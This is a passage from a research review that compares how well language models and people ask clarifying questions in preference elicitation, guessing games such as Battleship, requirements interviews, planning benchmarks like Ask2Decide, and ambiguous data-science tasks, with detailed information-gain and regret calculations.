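where an article's score is the sum of the reader's weights for its topics, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. Suppose a reader's weights are 1 for science, 0.5 for food, 0 for politics and −0.5 for sports. An article about science and food scores 1.5, and one about politics and sports scores −0.5. The difference is 2, so the reader has an 88 percent chance of choosing the first.

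The system calculates the expected information gain of each possible pair and picks the pair with the highest. A pair is informative if some of the remaining candidates would firmly choose one article and others would firmly choose the other. The answer reveals little if nearly all of them would choose the same article, or if every candidate would be torn between the two.

Fourth, GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and invents a headline and a short description for each article. Fifth, the system uses the answer to update its estimate of the user's preferences. It keeps a large sample of imaginary readers, each with their own ten weights, and gives more influence to those who would probably have given the same answer. In the example above, if the user chose the science and food article, the imaginary reader with those weights would count about seven times as much as one with exactly opposite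 tastes. The system then draws a new sample centred on the readers who fit best and returns to the third step.

Finally, GPT-4 rates each real article on the ten topics, and the statistical model uses these ratings and the estimated weights to predict which article the participant will choose.

### OPEN against GPT-4's own questions

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of questions and predictions, each with 39 to 48 US residents recruited through Prolific. After five minutes of questions, participants made the 15 test choices. The researchers had created these by randomly pairing 30 headlines and opening summaries from the *New York Times*. As with GATE, the score rewarded early improvements over the predictions made before any answers.

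The fairest test of the calculation compares OPEN's pairs with pairs that GPT-4 chose, using the same statistical model for the predictions. OPEN did better, and since GPT-4 had the same ten topics and the full conversation, the advantage came from how OPEN combined the topics. Neither method could add a topic to the list, so the comparison is no evidence that the list was complete.

The wording mattered too, because even a question with a high expected information gain is little use if people cannot understand it. Another group received OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of numbers with descriptions of the topics, and had to work out what was being compared. The predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being thoroughly confused.

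GPT-4's open-ended questions complicate the picture:

| Questions | Statistical model predicts | GPT-4 predicts |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's pairs | Best result overall | Far worse than open-ended questions |
| GPT-4's pairs | Worse than OPEN's pairs | Far worse than open-ended questions |
| GPT-4's open-ended questions | Not possible | Best result with this predictor |

When GPT-4 made the predictions, answers to open-ended questions were far more useful than choices between pairs, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had picked the pairs. One reason may be that an open-ended answer can contain more information. A choice between two articles gives at most one bit, while a person who says they like science but not finance has given a view on two topics and can add a third that nobody asked about. Typing takes longer than choosing, but participants had the same five minutes with every method.

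The other likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at learning from choices, as its poorer predictions from OPEN's questions and answers indicate. A model has to infer weights from a series of choices, whereas a user can state a preference directly in a sentence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies this problem in language models that see which flight a user picks in each round and have to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. It compares them with a program that updates its estimates by the rules of probability.

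The result could therefore mean that open-ended questions cover more of what matters, or only that they produce answers in the form GPT-4 handles best. Running the open-ended answers through the statistical model would have helped to decide between these explanations, but that model accepts only choices between pairs. Handa and colleagues suggested combining open-ended questions with their prediction method in future work.

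### Questions that felt complete

Participants in both studies rated coverage on a scale from 1 to 7, once after the questions and again after judging the test items. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had written their own paragraphs about articles rated the paragraphs' coverage 5.3 on average before the test and 3.9 after it. For the bread scenarios, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Li and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of what they leave out when they describe their preferences.

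The same thing happened with questions from a model. Participants in the study by Handa and colleagues felt that GPT-4's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the test articles. The high initial ratings did not come with more accurate predictions either. Anyone who surveyed these users right after the conversation, as a company might with a chatbot, would have concluded that the questions were good.

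The drop needs careful interpretation because the two ratings measured different things. Participants first rated how comprehensively the questions had characterized their preferences, then how well the questions had covered the important issues in the test examples. A person could reasonably think both that the questions had captured their main interests and that a particular set of 30 articles raised other issues. But a recommendation system has to choose among particular articles, so the second rating is closer to what matters in practice.

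The articles gave participants concrete options to react to, much as the prepared list of objectives did for the business students in Bond and colleagues' study. This may be a reason to show users a few real options before asking whether anything is missing, although neither study tried it.

Users were better at noticing repetition, and some of those who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained about it. One said that the chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way. Another felt that it ignored much of what they wrote, as though it had its own "agenda". Handa and colleagues found that the transcripts supported these complaints. They described the questions as repetitive and too dependent on the model's prior assumptions about users, even though GPT-4's instructions were to ask about different aspects of people's preferences each time. The questions still led to the best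 predictions of any method that relied on GPT-4 alone, so repetitive questions can be useful. It is unknown how much better the predictions would have been without the repetition.

Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance, then turned each ranking into weights that declined steadily or exponentially from the top. The rankings also predicted participants' choices poorly, whichever weights were used.

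A ranking leaves out information that the decision needs, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they like. Suppose two readers both rank science first, food second and sports third. If the first reader's weights are 3, 2 and 1.5, an article about food and sports beats one about science by 3.5 to 3. If the second reader's weights are 5, 1 and 0.5, the science article wins by 5 to 1.5. A ranking by importance also has no obvious place for a topic that the reader avoids. Predictions got worse even when the researchers reduced OPEN's own estimates to a ranking, so at least part of the loss comes from discarding the weights.

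A set of questions could therefore ask about every distinguishing attribute and still lead to the wrong choice. Asking readers whether they care about science, food and sports would cover all three topics, but both readers would say yes to each. One participant who had answered GPT-4's pairwise questions similarly said that the system should also have compared their earlier choices with one another. OPEN's comparisons are designed to do this by making people choose between combinations of topics.

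### Which attributes went unasked?

Neither study reported which attributes the questions had missed. Participants rated coverage with a number and did not have to name what was missing. The researchers did not count how many relevant attributes each conversation addressed, or report the share of questions about incidental ones. A wrong prediction could mean that the model had failed to ask about something, or that the system had misjudged how much an attribute mattered or misread an answer.

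For email addresses, counting the requirements that GPT-4 asked about would have been fairly easy. Li and colleagues wrote the 54 test items to probe known requirements, including special characters, length, foreign-language characters and the rules for each part of an address. They could have checked each conversation against that list and seen whether predictions failed on the requirements that GPT-4 had not asked about. They could have run a similar check on the bread scenarios, which they designed with a range of moral philosophies in mind.

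The questions about articles may have missed preferences other than topic. Both studies told GPT-4 to learn which *topics* interest the user, and all ten attributes in OPEN's list are topics. Li and colleagues mention that readers may also care about an article's length, writing style and source. An open-ended question can still bring up preferences other than topic, while a choice between two topics leaves no room for them. For example, one participant, asked which online communities they used, volunteered that they disliked feeds that were too generic.

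The test could hide some of these gaps. OPEN's test articles all came from one newspaper, and participants saw only a headline and summary, so a preference for certain sources or for short articles had little chance to affect the score. Tone could matter more. The articles included one on what to cook that week and another on the fighting to govern Myanmar. A reader who wanted a rest from bad news might prefer the cooking article, but OPEN could represent that choice only as a liking for food or a dislike of politics. It would then probably misjudge a cheerful article about politics. The researchers acknowledged that the fixed list of attributes was a limitation and suggested that a future system could look for new ones when its uncertainty increased.

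## How do model-written questions compare with people's and with the best possible?

The studies of news readers showed that some questions worked better than others, but not how good the questions could have been, because nobody had a list of every taste a reader might have. In a guessing game, all the possibilities are known, so a computer can work out the answer to a question under each one and calculate the question's expected information gain exactly, or almost exactly if it uses a large sample of them.

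Much of this research uses Battleship, a board game in which players search a grid for hidden ships. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, analysed 605 questions that 40 people had typed while looking at partly uncovered boards. They treated each question as a small program. For example, "How long is the blue ship?" becomes an instruction to count the blue tiles. A computer can run that program on every arrangement of ships that fits the visible part of the board. If the count is always the same, the player would learn nothing by asking the question.

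People's questions are a useful standard, but better ones are possible. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found in *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (2018) that players asked many useful questions but rarely the best available.

Using the same boards, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, calculated that people's questions provided an average of 1.27 bits of information and GPT-4's 0.77. These averages can exceed one bit because an answer could be a number, a colour or a square. About 97 percent of people's questions could teach the player something, compared with 59 percent of GPT-4's, although part of that gap comes from questions that did not translate into a working program. When a computer picked the most informative of ten GPT-4 questions, its pick was more informative than the average person's question, but not than the best human questions.

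### Battleship for two

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest comparison, using a game called Collaborative Battleship. One player, the Captain, looks for four ships on an eight-by-eight board and can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards, swapping roles. Three language models then played Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

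The calculation allows for one wrong answer in ten, so even a question that splits the possibilities in half provides only 0.531 bits. The score in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that could teach nothing | Questions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
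| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| Llama-4-Scout, best of up to 10 | 0.469 | 0.2% | 14.8 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o, best of up to 10 | 0.476 | 1.2% | 14.3 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5, best of up to 10 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 7.7 | 0.698 |

A yes/no question provides less information when its answer is easy to predict. On average, people's questions provided as much information as a question with about a one-in-five chance of a yes, and GPT-5's provided as much as one with about a one-in-three chance. People's questions varied a lot in how much they provided. "Is orange vert?", about the direction of the orange ship, provided 0.52 bits, close to the maximum, while a question about the bottom left corner provided 0.12. One of Llama-4-Scout's questions was whether there was a ship in row A, when the answer was already certain.

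GPT-5 asked better questions than people did, and the two older models asked worse ones. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap between people and the two older models no longer describes current models.

In the last three rows, each model wrote up to ten questions per turn and a program picked the most informative. The program tested each question on a weighted sample of possible boards, much as OPEN did with imaginary readers. With this help, Llama-4-Scout's questions were as informative as GPT-5's unaided ones, so the small model could write good questions but needed the program to identify them.

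### Good questions and lost games

The better questions raised the scores of the two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, by only 0.026 and 0.021, and GPT-5 scored slightly lower than before. When Grand and colleagues instead kept the models' own questions and let the program choose the shots, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.685 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.727, so the models had been getting useful answers but firing in the wrong places.

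A program that asked no questions and always fired at the tile most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, practically the same as the human average. Among the human pairs, though, those who asked more questions tended to score higher.

The best results came when a program chose the questions, chose the shots and decided when to ask. With this setup, Llama-4-Scout reached 0.764 and GPT-4o reached 0.782. Both beat people in about 82 percent of matched comparisons and beat GPT-5 in 67 percent.

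Better questions helped more in a second game, a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters, eight questions and one guess. Picking the most informative question raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30 to 45 percent and GPT-4o's from 62 to 73 percent. Letting the program make the guess as well raised the rates further, to 72 and 90 percent. Each figure comes from about 60 games, so the smaller differences are imprecise. One likely reason for the contrast with Battleship is that a Guess Who? player can check each answer against a written list of traits, whereas a Battleship player has to work out where whole ships would fit.

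*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a test based on the physical properties of objects, included a program that always chose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. The program beat every language model in the main comparison but succeeded in only 51 percent of games, because it often assigned a high probability to the wrong candidate.

### The questions a model considers and rejects

Models that reason in writing often consider several questions before they reply, so researchers can compare the question a model asked with those it passed over. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, made this comparison using a game in which the model guesses which of the world's 40 most populous cities the other player has in mind. In half of the conditions, the model saw an up-to-date list of the remaining cities, grouped by region and country. In the rest,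 it saw only the conversation so far.

The researchers used another language model to extract the candidate questions from the reasoning of two Qwen3 models, then worked out how much each question would have narrowed the list. The random-choice column below is one divided by the number of questions considered.

| Model and condition | Questions considered per turn | Chose the best | Random choice | Bits from chosen question | Bits from best question |
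|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, list shown | 5.9 | 26% | 17% | 0.77 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, list shown | 5.1 | 36% | 20% | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-30B, list hidden | 7.6 | 25% | 13% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, list hidden | 9.7 | 19% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The models chose the best question only 19 to 36 percent of the time, but they probably chose better than this suggests because "best" was defined partly in hindsight. The researchers measured how much a question would have narrowed the list given the true answer, which the model did not know. Suppose all 40 cities remain. A question that divides them in half always gives one bit, while naming a single city gives 5.3 bits if the guess is right and 0.04 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.17. If the guess is right, the analysis treats it as the better question, although a sensible player would have divided the list. With the list shown,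 the best questions for the larger model averaged 1.40 bits, more than any yes/no question can provide on average before the answer is known.

Hiding the list seems to have made the models worse at writing questions more than at choosing among them. They still picked the best question nearly twice as often as chance would, but that question was much less informative than the best one when the list was visible. This is limited evidence of what happens when a model has to think of the possibilities as well as divide them up, and even here the models knew that the answer was a city.

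Reasoning helped most when the list was hidden. In those games, Qwen3-8B found the city 94 percent of the time with reasoning and 8 percent without it. Llama-3.1-8B, which did not reason in this way, found it 81 percent of the time, so not every model needed written reasoning to do well.

Questions gave the most information early in the game and less as the possibilities narrowed. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because three equally likely cities cannot be divided in half. But a model without the list also has to remember what earlier answers ruled out and put the clues together. Without reasoning or the list, Qwen3-8B collected on average 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify one city out of 40, but it almost never named the right one. Pedrozo and colleagues would have missed this if they had counted only the model's wins.

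### Guessing without a list of candidates

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), the model had up to 50 turns to identify one of 858 everyday objects, such as an abacus, by asking another language model questions in any form. It had no list of candidates, so it had to choose whether to ask about material, size, purpose or something else.

Without a list, it's harder to calculate how much a question reveals, so Hutson and colleagues tried two measures. Both are based on the effect of the answer the player received, not the effect the player could have expected before asking.

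The simpler measure uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. After each answer, a program keeps only the objects that ConceptNet links to something in the answer. The information gained is

log₂(candidates before ÷ candidates after)

so reducing 1,000 objects to 250 gives 2 bits. This measure depends on what ConceptNet happens to contain.

The other measure follows a set of concepts instead of objects. If the answer is that the object is shiny and metallic, a language model might give "metal" a score of 0.9 and "steel" 0.7. A program increases the weight of each concept according to its score, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and measures how far they have moved:

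gain = Σ new weight × log(new weight ÷ old weight)

When the average gain per question was one standard deviation higher, games were 43 percent shorter by this measure and 19 percent shorter by the ConceptNet measure.

The stronger result needs careful interpretation because the formula heavily rewards novelty. A concept that has not come up before gets an old weight of one in a trillion, which makes the ratio very large. Suppose the program has given equal weight to "metal" and "kitchen". An answer that adds "sharp" with a score of 0.9 gains about 200 times as much as one that supports "metal" with the same score. The measure therefore reflects whether questions keep raising new subjects more than how many objects they rule out, which makes it less like information gain but arguably closer to coverage.

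Experiments that changed how the model asked questions provide better evidence. With no restrictions on its questions, Llama-3.3 70B identified 39 percent of the objects. It tended to ask near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, New York or Germany, much as Mixtral kept returning to one reader's interest in post-apocalyptic fiction. Only 6 percent of Llama's questions were open-ended. When the researchers stopped it from asking two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose to 80 percent. When they made it ask open-ended questions until it was ready to guess, the rate reached 97 percent.

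Open-ended questions have an advantage here. "What is it made of?" gets a useful answer for any object, while a "no" to "Is it metal?" rules out only metal. As with the news readers, answers to open-ended questions can also mention an attribute that nobody asked about.

Without such rules, two of the researchers identified 96 percent of their objects and two volunteers new to the game identified 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for Llama. Four people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. Llama had enough information about objects to match the people, but its questions usually made poor use of it.

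### Questions written by people for real requests

In web search, model-written questions can beat human ones. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, took vague searches from a public collection that includes human-written clarifying questions. For each search, crowdworkers ranked four questions by language models and one by a person, and they put the human questions last overall. They preferred questions from a method that ran GPT-4 several times with different amounts of randomness, then kept the candidates that a model scored highest.

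The human-written questions averaged 10 words, and 81 percent called for a yes or no. The winning method's questions averaged 16 words, and 73 percent offered a choice of answers. If someone searches for "Java", asking whether they mean the programming language, the island or the coffee shows which one they mean in one turn, while asking only about the programming language may make another question necessary.

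Siro and colleagues then added each question and a simulated answer to the original search. A Llama-based ranking program scored 0.704 out of 1 for the order of its first ten results with the winning method's questions, 0.693 with GPT-4's ordinary questions, and 0.622 with human ones. Most other comparisons also favoured the winning method, but when only the first five results counted, the same program scored 0.509 with human questions and 0.415 with the winning method's.

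These gains come partly from the wording of the questions, which became part of the search. A question that listed several meanings could add useful terms whatever the user replied. The comparison also relied on a language model to play the user. When the researchers paired the human questions with human answers instead, nearly all the search scores improved.

A second collection, ShARC, contains users' questions about regulations, such as who is eligible for a benefit. The answer depends on whether the user meets particular conditions. About 87 percent of the clarifying questions written by people checked one of these conditions, compared with 26 percent of GPT-5.1's, which were more often about the user's general situation. GPT-5.1 had seen the user's question but not the regulation. Language-model judges nevertheless rated its questions 9.15 out of 10 for usefulness and the human ones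 6.92. The researchers sorted questions by their wording, so they may have missed some that checked a condition in another way. Still, a high usefulness rating is weak evidence that a question addresses the condition on which the answer depends.

### What the games say about preferences

Battleship and the city game test how efficiently a player divides a set that someone else has defined. In Guess Who?, the instructions also list 17 traits for every character, from hair colour to nose shape. Llama-4-Scout's share of questions that could yield no information fell from 18.5 percent in Battleship to 0.6 percent in Guess Who?, and GPT-4o's fell from 14.6 percent to zero. The games differ in other ways, but a written list of traits must make it easier to find one worth asking about. A chatbot choosing a restaurant gets no such description of its user. If it never considers noise level, it won't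 ask about it, even if every question it does ask splits the candidates exactly in half.

Every remaining difference also matters in the games, because the player has to find one particular city or character. In the restaurant example, that would make a question about music as good as one about noise. The person answering in a game can look at the board, whereas people can overlook their own preferences, as the students in Bond and colleagues' study did.

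The skills that do carry over are avoiding empty questions, changing the subject and using the answers. GPT-5 already avoided empty questions in Battleship, and a simple rule got Llama to change the subject. Thinking of the right subject is a separate skill, and a guessing game can test it only if the model has to come up with the possibilities itself. In *Re-Search* (2026), a model receives a research problem and asks yes/no questions to work out the idea behind a particular paper, with no list of ideas to choose from. How well it did depended largely on its early questions.

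Interviews about new software are closer to asking about preferences, because the interviewer has to find out what a client wants. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o conduct 33 such interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. The researchers had drawn up 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort from the descriptions that participants read. They compared a short prompt, with three sentences instructing GPT-4o to "bombard" the client with questions, one at a time, and a long prompt with detailed guidance on good interviewing.

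With the short instructions, the interviews brought out 61 percent of the requirements fully and another 13 percent in part. The long instructions led to fewer of the mistakes that interviewing courses teach people to avoid, such as failing to summarize at the end, but did not bring out more requirements.

Korn and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with students who had conducted 18 earlier interviews after some training, and found that both made a similar number of mistakes. The comparison did not include how many requirements the students uncovered, so it does not show whether people would have missed fewer requirements than GPT-4o.

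Every requirement came up in at least one of GPT-4o's interviews with the short instructions, either because the model asked about it or because the client volunteered it, but a typical interview missed about a quarter of them entirely. The clients were working from a script, and real salon owners might want things that weren't on the researchers' list.

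## Do models ask about the facts that change the decision?

In the software interviews, Korn and colleagues could count the requirements that GPT-4o missed, but they could not measure how much each omission would have harmed the finished product. Tang and colleagues' benchmark, Ask2Decide, allows that measurement because a computer can check whether each hidden fact changes the best plan. Its 43 planning tasks include routing deliveries, rostering nurses and assigning flights to gates. The hidden facts are mostly about operations rather than people's tastes.

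### What it costs not to know a fact

In each task, a language model acts as the planner. It receives a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or another language model, knows four to eight facts that the records lack. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed. The planner can ask questions, run optimisation software and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the planner can revise it up to twice.

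A plan that breaks one of the day's real constraints has a loss of 1. For any other plan, when the aim is to keep a cost low,

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) ÷ cost of the best plan

up to a maximum of 1. A route 20 percent longer than necessary therefore has a loss of 0.2. The importance of a hidden fact h is its *regret*:

Δ(h) = min over x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

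Each plan x that the model could submit has two possible losses, one if h holds and one if it does not. The formula takes the larger loss for each plan, and regret is the smallest of these. It is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner does not know whether h holds. If regret is zero, one plan is best in both cases, so learning whether h holds cannot improve the decision. Unlike the value of information, which is an average, regret depends only on the worst case, so calculating it requires no probabilities.

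In the ride-planning task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door, and the aim is to minimize the total distance driven. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. A plan that misses the earlier deadline has a loss of 1 if that deadline applies. A plan that meets it works with either deadline, but is at least 35.3 percent longer than the best plan for 11:40. The safest choice is to meet the earlier deadline, so the regret is 0.353.

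Vehicle 2's new deadline, 10:40, is less important than it looks, because one of the best plans already brings the vehicle back by then. Tang and colleagues use the term *twin* for a fact like this, which resembles an important one but doesn't matter to the decision. Its regret is zero whether the planner has only the records or also has all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret if the planner knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
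|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The 25-minute ride limit has no effect at first because, going by the records, a shortest plan already meets it. Once the other facts rule out that plan, keeping to the limit adds 14.1 percent to the distance.

A fact can lower profit by a lot and still have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from 3,250 dollars to 2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. The true price of maltose does change the recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

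LHAW, a benchmark from Scale Labs, uses a rougher method that needs no exact formula. It removes a piece of information from a task, lets AI agents attempt the task, and classifies the missing piece as outcome-critical, divergent or benign based on how the agents behave. This works for a wider range of tasks, but an important detail could look benign if the agents happened to guess it.

### Relevant facts and their twins

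Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. The table gives the share of each kind of fact that the models learned before submitting their first plan, and the average loss of that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss | Loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
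| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only slightly more often than they learned twins. The operator volunteered some of these facts, but the result is similar when only facts targeted by a question are counted. By that count, the models learned 36 to 39 percent of relevant facts and 27 to 31 percent of twins.

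Almost all of this difference comes from the smaller tasks. Seventeen of the tasks are large, with many flights, ships or work orders, and on these the three models learned twins at least as often as relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per large task, the most of any model, and learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins. On the 26 smaller tasks, it learned about 62 percent of the relevant facts and 42 percent of the twins, as calculated from the published averages. It was therefore fairly good at finding the relevant facts in smaller tasks, which its overall difference of 11 points obscures.

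Task size probably matters because it changes how the model has to search. The easiest tasks list six or seven possible plans, so a model can consider what would rule out each one. A large task has too many objects to ask about within the limit of 15 operator messages, so the model has to work out which objects could affect the plan before it asks.

The models' plans broke real constraints much more often when facts were missing. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan broke one in 58 percent of tasks, and the other models' first plans did so in 79 to 98 percent. When the four models had every fact from the start, the rates fell to between 5 and 28 percent. On the easy and medium tasks, losses were close to zero when the models had all the facts, so nearly all the loss on those tasks came from facts they had failed to find out. On the large tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 even with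 all the facts, so the planning was also too hard for it.

However, the losses exaggerate how badly the models asked, because missing a single constraint can make a plan impossible. A planner that discovers two of three relevant facts can have a loss of 1, the same as one that discovers none. The share of facts a model learned better measures the quality of its questions.

### How people respond to a wrong plan

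A planner that asks poor questions could still recover if users explained what was wrong with its plan. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. Participants could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. When a language model with simple instructions played the operator, only 7 percent of replies left out the fact.

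Simulated users of this simple kind are therefore much more forthcoming than people after the planner makes a mistake, so they can make recovering from poor questions look easier. They were not more helpful at every stage, though. The first plan was impossible in 33 percent of sessions with people and 49 percent with the simple simulated operator. After revisions, the figures fell to 8 and 6 percent.

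Tang and colleagues built a more realistic simulated operator from the sessions and used it in the main tests. It left out the correcting fact in 48 percent of its replies to wrong plans. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 of the tasks, changing the operator raised some individual scores and lowered others, but first plans were much worse with either operator than when the planner had all the facts.

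The participants were not dispatchers or nurses, and they read the facts from notes. The study therefore measures how people pass on facts they have in front of them. A real user would also have to remember the facts and recognise which ones matter, which the study does not measure.

### Was it a mistake to ask about a twin?

Asking when vehicle 2 has to be back did not change the plan, because the answer was 10:40. The question was not necessarily a waste, since an answer of 9:30 might have forced a change. Regret usually compares the value in the records with the true value, but a planner deciding whether to ask has to consider every answer it might receive.

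Suppose the planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the records are right about vehicle 2, a 10 percent chance that the deadline is 10:40 and a 10 percent chance that it is 9:30. The plan it favours works in the first two cases and fails in the third, so its expected loss is 0.1. A more cautious plan that allows for 9:30 is 20 percent longer than necessary in the other two cases, so its expected loss is 0.18. If the planner asks, it can choose the best plan whatever the answer. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.1 to zero, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the answer won't change the plan.

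Even an ideal planner would therefore sometimes ask about twins, so the share of twins learned is not an error rate. Comparing it with the share of relevant facts learned is still useful because a planner can often tell which question is more promising. For example, if its draft plan has vehicle 1 out until 11:30 and vehicle 2 back by 9:45, an earlier deadline is more likely to conflict with vehicle 1's schedule. Tang and colleagues did not calculate how far apart the two shares would be for an ideal planner, so it is hard to judge how poor a difference of 5 to 12 points is. The result on the large tasks is easier to interpret because there was no clear difference, and the models' questions were about as likely to uncover a twin as a fact that mattered.

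The benchmark also makes asking harder than it would normally be. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. Without this rule, the planner could get every fact with one message, and the test would not show whether it could think of the right things to ask about. But a real dispatcher would probably answer such a general question by mentioning the vehicle that has to be back early, so models might learn more in practice, at least from users who can remember what matters.

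Each model attempted each task only once, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is 42 to 63 percent for relevant facts and 30 to 53 percent for twins. These intervals overlap, but the overlap is only a rough guide to whether the two shares differ, because both come from the same tasks.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to personal preferences is that predicting preferences takes a different kind of knowledge. To know which vehicle's deadline matters, a model has to reason about a particular set of routes. It could learn that diners may care about noise from the many restaurant reviews that mention it, so a model could be good at predicting preferences even if it is poor at reasoning about routes. Ask2Decide is strong evidence that models have trouble predicting which facts will affect a complicated plan, but only weak evidence about whether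 they overlook common human preferences.

### Personal details that never affect a choice

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested preferences more directly in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, although with artificial users. In their benchmark, ActiveWebPref, an assistant performs a series of tasks for the same user, such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and scheduling meetings. Each user has 27 attributes, including a seat preference and a hotel budget, and the assistant starts out knowing about half of them. Some attributes, like the user's favourite colour, are *distractors*, which sound personal but never affect the result of any task.

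One version of the assistant had a language model, Qwen3-8B, rank the unknown attributes by how much they were worth knowing, and this version learned every unknown distractor. Another version, which calculated how much each answer would improve future tasks and subtracted a penalty for asking, learned none of them.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks. The ranking method had no rule for stopping when the remaining questions were not worth asking. It asked an average of 11.3 questions out of a possible 13.5, so it would have learned most of the distractors in almost any order. The calculation used sample tasks that showed which attributes could affect a result. Favourite colour had no effect in any of them, so the calculated benefit of asking about it had to be zero.

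A fairer comparison limits each method to the question budget the calculation used. Here, a question counts as unnecessary if its answer did not help in the next ten tasks.

| How the assistant chose what to ask | Questions per user | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's ranking | 3.0 | 70% |
| Random order | 3.7 | 70% |
| Attributes needed most often first | 3.8 | 59% |
| Attributes with the largest effect first | 3.7 | 46% |
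| Calculated benefit minus cost | 3.7 | 39% |

Qwen3-8B did no better than chance, even though it was given a list of attributes to choose from. When the score included a penalty for asking questions, users did slightly worse with its ranking than with an assistant that asked nothing. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the researchers turned off its written reasoning, so the result does not show how well a leading model would choose.

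The calculation's 39 percent share of unnecessary questions is also relevant to the argument about twins, because each question was expected to be worth asking. The share fell to 3 percent for a program that knew the answers and the future tasks in advance. Poor estimates may explain some of the difference, but some is unavoidable because an assistant can't know beforehand that an answer will leave its choices unchanged.

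An attribute that is incidental to the current task may matter in later ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a seat preference that improves each booking by 0.05 once known, where asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15. Asking is not worthwhile for one flight, but it is for four, when the benefit reaches 0.20. Over 20 tasks, 34 percent of the unknown preferences worth learning were worthwhile only because of future tasks. A method that valued questions only by their effect on the current task learned 5 percent of these preferences, while one that included future tasks learned 80 percent. Researchers who count questions about incidental attributes therefore need to say whether they are considering one decision or a series.

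Over ten tasks, the average result after costs was modestly higher with the longer view (6.76) than with the shorter one (6.66). The difference was larger over 20 tasks among users who had such preferences.

### Asking the wrong question or not asking

A model may fail to learn something important because it asks about the wrong subject or because it does not ask at all. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures using data-science tasks, which, like those in Ask2Decide, concern technical matters. In 51 tasks, the model has to predict one column of a table, but the instructions do not say which of two columns is intended, and their names, val_1 and val_2, give no clue. In another 61, the instructions omit how the predictions will be scored. The model can ask one question of up to 50 words before it starts work. The researchers also gave the models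 the complete version of each task.

When the instructions simply allowed a question, the five models asked one in 79 to 100 percent of the incomplete tasks, but also in 33 to 100 percent of the complete ones. Most of the unnecessary questions were about style, repeated something already in the instructions, or requested help the task did not allow. On the complete versions of the column tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about the user's style preferences 88 percent of the time. Users might well rate such questions highly because they make an assistant seem attentive, but the answers could not improve the score in these tasks.

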